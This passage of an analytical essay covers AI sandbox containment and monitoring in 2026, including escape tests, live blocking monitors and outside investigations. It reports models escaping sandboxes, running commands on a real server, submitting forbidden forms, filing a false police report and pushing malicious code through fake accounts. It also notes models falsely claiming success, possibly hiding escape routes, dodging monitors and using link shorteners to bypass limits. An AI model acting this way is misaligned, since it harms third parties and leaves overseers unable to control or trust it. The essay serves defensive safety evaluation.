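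Anthropic also has the model under test look for holes in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for mistakes, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, keep the internet disconnected, and ideally run the exercise inside a second sandbox. Testers must also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task legitimately often try to finish it illegitimately.

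The prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic asks for instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a working connection. The claim was false in all four of the company's incidents, and a model given that claim may treat a working connection as part of a simulation.

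There is decent evidence that such wording helps. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions made the models reach outside 68% to 96% less often, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The newest models still did so in about 2% of cases or fewer, and the older Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter. A few sentences in a prompt take little effort to add, so every test should have them, but at a 2% rate a model would still reach outside in 200 of 10,000 runs.

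### Stopping a run that goes wrong

Anthropic also built a classifier that checks a model's actions as they happen for escape attempts, aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in their own runs. The monitor must have the exercise's permitted scope to check all three against.

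Blocking first and alerting afterwards suits agents because they work fast enough to do a lot of damage in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows before an alert.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents and found that the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The automatic mode in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Invented incidents would be a harder test of the live monitors, as with the search of old transcripts, because the monitors' builders already knew about the real incidents.

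Such a test should continue after the alarm. A scripted agent can start a background program on a second machine, launch a sub-agent and then do something forbidden. If the monitor ends the main task but the background program keeps going, the run hasn't fully stopped.

False alarms do more harm when they end a run than when they are queued for review. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and a run takes 2,000 actions, false alarms will end about 18% of runs, some of them after many hours. Staff will then want to loosen the monitor or overrule it.

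Human review can fail in the same way. Anthropic checks its training environments (the practice tasks on which models learn through rewards) for faults that let a model cheat. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also slip environments with known faults into the review queue and count how many the reviewers let through.

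Live monitoring is harder during training because each attempt changes the model. If the monitor ends an attempt and the model loses its reward, the model may learn to hide from the monitor and still try to leave the sandbox. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier meant to avoid this. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

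OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays but continued development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were taking steps such as giving new models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training.

### What the searches of past runs found

During the August pause, Anthropic used automated monitors to search the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used some misconfigurations, but none of this compromised any system outside the sandbox.

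These harmless cases need quick repairs, because if one model can open a file it shouldn't be able to reach, the next may find a password in it. A functional test would have recorded a failure each time, whatever the model did afterward. A monthly count of such misconfigurations would also show whether the new checks before each run were working.

The search then widened to tests unrelated to hacking. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. After getting an error from a university's scientific tool, one model found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Another submitted a form even though it had been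 told to stop before that step. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* describes a third that sent the Philadelphia police a false murder report, which ended up as spam and went no further.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

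The models were supposed to have live web access in these tests, but Anthropic has since cut off that access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 of the institute's runs with Mythos 5, nine of which went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one of the nine, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). At a rate of nine in 43, ten trial runs with a person watching would have had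 about a 90% chance of including at least one that went beyond scope in this way.

Offline tests on a stored copy of the web can't show how a model handles a site that changes or replies, and customers will connect the same model to the live web anyway. The developer therefore needs a way to decide when to restore web access.

Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in a replay, which is encouraging, but the engineers again knew the cases beforehand. Testing the tools on dummy websites that the engineers hadn't seen would give better evidence. For example, models had used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools, so a tester could set up a permitted address that redirects to a forbidden one. Another dummy site could offer a form that the model has been told not to submit. Each site would record what it received, so the result wouldn't depend on the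 model's account.

### Using a model as the tester

Unlike a script, which tries only the routes its author listed, a model can read an unfamiliar configuration, guess where a mistake might be and change its approach when access is refused.

Anthropic has strong evidence of this from its filters against biological weapons. It built an automated system to look for ways past the filters and compared the results with those of outside researchers in its bug bounty programme. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Filters are a different target from sandboxes, but a tester that can repeat a broad search in two days would be useful for both.

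Models can also find weaknesses that a connection test does not cover. The UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters even if no data leaves the sandbox, because an agent that knows whose machine it is on can better guess passwords and whether it is being tested.

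A model's failure to escape a sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios in which a model tries to retrieve a protected file from the machine that hosts its sandbox. In March, the leading models exploited common configuration mistakes, but they failed at attacks on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and discovered no new flaws. They did better when they could work for longer. In July, OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws.

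Even with the same model and sandbox, it takes many failed attempts to show that escapes are rare. After 100 supervised attempts without an escape, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of attempts would succeed. An evaluation of 5,000 runs could still produce nearly 150 escapes. For a 95% chance of no escapes in those 5,000 runs, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 97,000, and establishing that with the same confidence would take roughly 290,000 failed attempts. The calculation assumes that agents work alone, whereas OpenAI's agents shared what they found.

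A model may also fail to escape because it stopped too early. In SandboxEscapeBench, some models stopped when they made no progress, and some reported success before they had finished. A tester can control for this by planting a vulnerability of known difficulty. If the model misses it, the search was too shallow, and its failure to find other vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. The planted vulnerability should lead only into the second sandbox, which should use a different kind of isolation so that the flaw that lets a model out of the first doesn't also let it out of the second.

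Another drawback of using only the model under test is that it might leave a way out unreported to keep it for later. Running a second model from another family, or giving a skilled person the same access, makes the result less dependent on one model's honesty, but adds computing costs and hours of supervision.

### A model's willingness to leave and the strength of the barrier

Telling a model to escape its sandbox tests whether the barrier holds. To learn what a model does without being told to escape, Anthropic gives it an ordinary task in a sandbox that already has a hole. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. These results appear to come from the same test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani described later that month,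 using a narrower definition of misuse.

| Claude model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Misused what it found, on the narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The narrower definition counts only uses that any reasonable reading of the task would forbid. The broadest definition also counts looking outside or trying to, and under it the newest models' rates were 21% to 32%. A company could truthfully quote 1%, 3% or 30% for nearly the same behaviour, so a reader comparing two developers needs to know which definition each one used.

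These figures don't measure how strong a normal sandbox is, because the researchers deliberately weakened every sandbox they tested. They built 26 sandboxes from five common tools, gave each sandbox an easy flaw or configuration mistake, and put a second, sealed sandbox around them.

If 1% of a developer's sandboxes had such a hole and models used holes at the rates in the first column, 10,000 runs would lead to roughly 39 escapes by Mythos 5 and about three by Mythos 5.2. That large improvement required no change to the sandboxes, but closing the holes would have prevented all the escapes.

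The real numbers could be higher or lower. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so ordinary work should lead to fewer escapes. Hacking evaluations could lead to more, because they reward persistence. A more capable model would also find sandbox holes that a weaker one missed. Kaviani expects models to keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

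The low rates may also reflect caution during tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. In the weakened sandboxes, the four newest models raised the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, versus 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether suspicion or training explains the better behaviour. Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about the same question in the institute's tests. Until someone settles it, engineers should probably build sandboxes as if the next model will behave like Mythos 5.

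Developers have no widely accepted score for a sandbox's strength. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of the software company Coder favours a draft scheme that rates seven layers of protection separately, starting at 0 for no enforcement. A layer gets 1 if the agent can ignore the restriction, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the setting. This would make designs easier to compare, but it would rate a restriction by how it is supposed to work, so someone would still have to test whether it was switched on.

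### Isolated environments, signed traffic and central records

Anthropic has also been working on protections that would apply to everything it runs. In May, it wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The SL5 draft's design depends on an isolated network, so a developer that shares this doubt needs software controls that can withstand capable agents in the meantime.

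By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and run work in them to measure how much productivity researchers would lose. It had listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the lost productivity, though other developers would find one very useful.

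Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal. The earlier wording in *Previous goals* also called for matching physical security, which the company set aside in favour of other work. The prototype is therefore reasonable evidence of how isolation affects researchers' work, but not of how well the isolated environments would resist an intruder.

A second project checks where a model's answers come from. Anthropic now signs all the text tokens that pass through its internal systems. A signing system typically uses a secret key to calculate a code from a message, then sends the code with it. If anyone changes the message on the way, the code no longer matches when the receiver checks it. The signatures have already revealed one very rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

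That is a good sign, because nobody had planted the fault. But one accident isn't enough to estimate what share of deliberate changes the system would catch. An engineer can measure that share by altering single tokens, deleting part of an answer and resending an old signed answer. In the last test, the old signature would still be valid, so only a check on the time or sequence would reveal the repeat.

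A signature shows that a message hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not which model wrote it. Anthropic's prototype for "inference verification" checks that answers came from a particular set of weights. Researchers had proposed similar checks to catch stolen weights hidden in answers, but Anthropic's stated concern was an attacker who secretly modifies a model after training. To test the checker, an engineer would swap in slightly altered models and find the smallest change it detects.

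Anthropic's third goal is to have comprehensive central records of all its critical AI development activity by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats from outsiders, staff and the company's own models. This would address a weakness seen at OpenAI, whose responders in July didn't know what colleagues had learned in June. It would also help with cases like the unlogged agent that deleted cluster jobs at Anthropic.

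Engineers can test whether the central records are "comprehensive". One can start a harmless, uniquely labelled job on every kind of system, including notebooks, build runners and partners' environments, and count how many of these jobs appear in the records. Another can disconnect one source of logs and time how long it takes someone to notice. Since Anthropic decides which activities are critical, an auditor should also pick a few activities that it left out and ask why. The records will need strict access controls, as an auditor's account does.

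### Depending on partners and outside investigators

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the August rules. The July incidents showed that a commitment isn't enough, because Anthropic and Irregular had each believed that the environments were sealed. Since every one of these tests depends on Anthropic's model service, Anthropic could also refuse to answer prompts from an environment until that environment had sent in a fresh, passing check. This would prevent partners from carelessly skipping the check, though a dishonest partner might still fake it. Partners' work would also stop whenever the checking system broke.

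The agreement for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents had good terms. It gave METR eight weeks (with an option to extend) and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it allowed employees to share confidential information. Anthropic found the transcripts with the fourth incident while assembling material for METR, so the investigation helped before it had properly begun.

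noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR was not paid for its earlier investigation at OpenAI and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their board.

METR had much less information for its review of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

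Secrecy was a bigger problem in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it was separate from the incident investigation. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

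That defence is fairly strong for research methods, but it would not justify withholding basic figures on containment tests, such as their coverage and staff response times. In its October update, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them, what access they would need and how to protect their independence.
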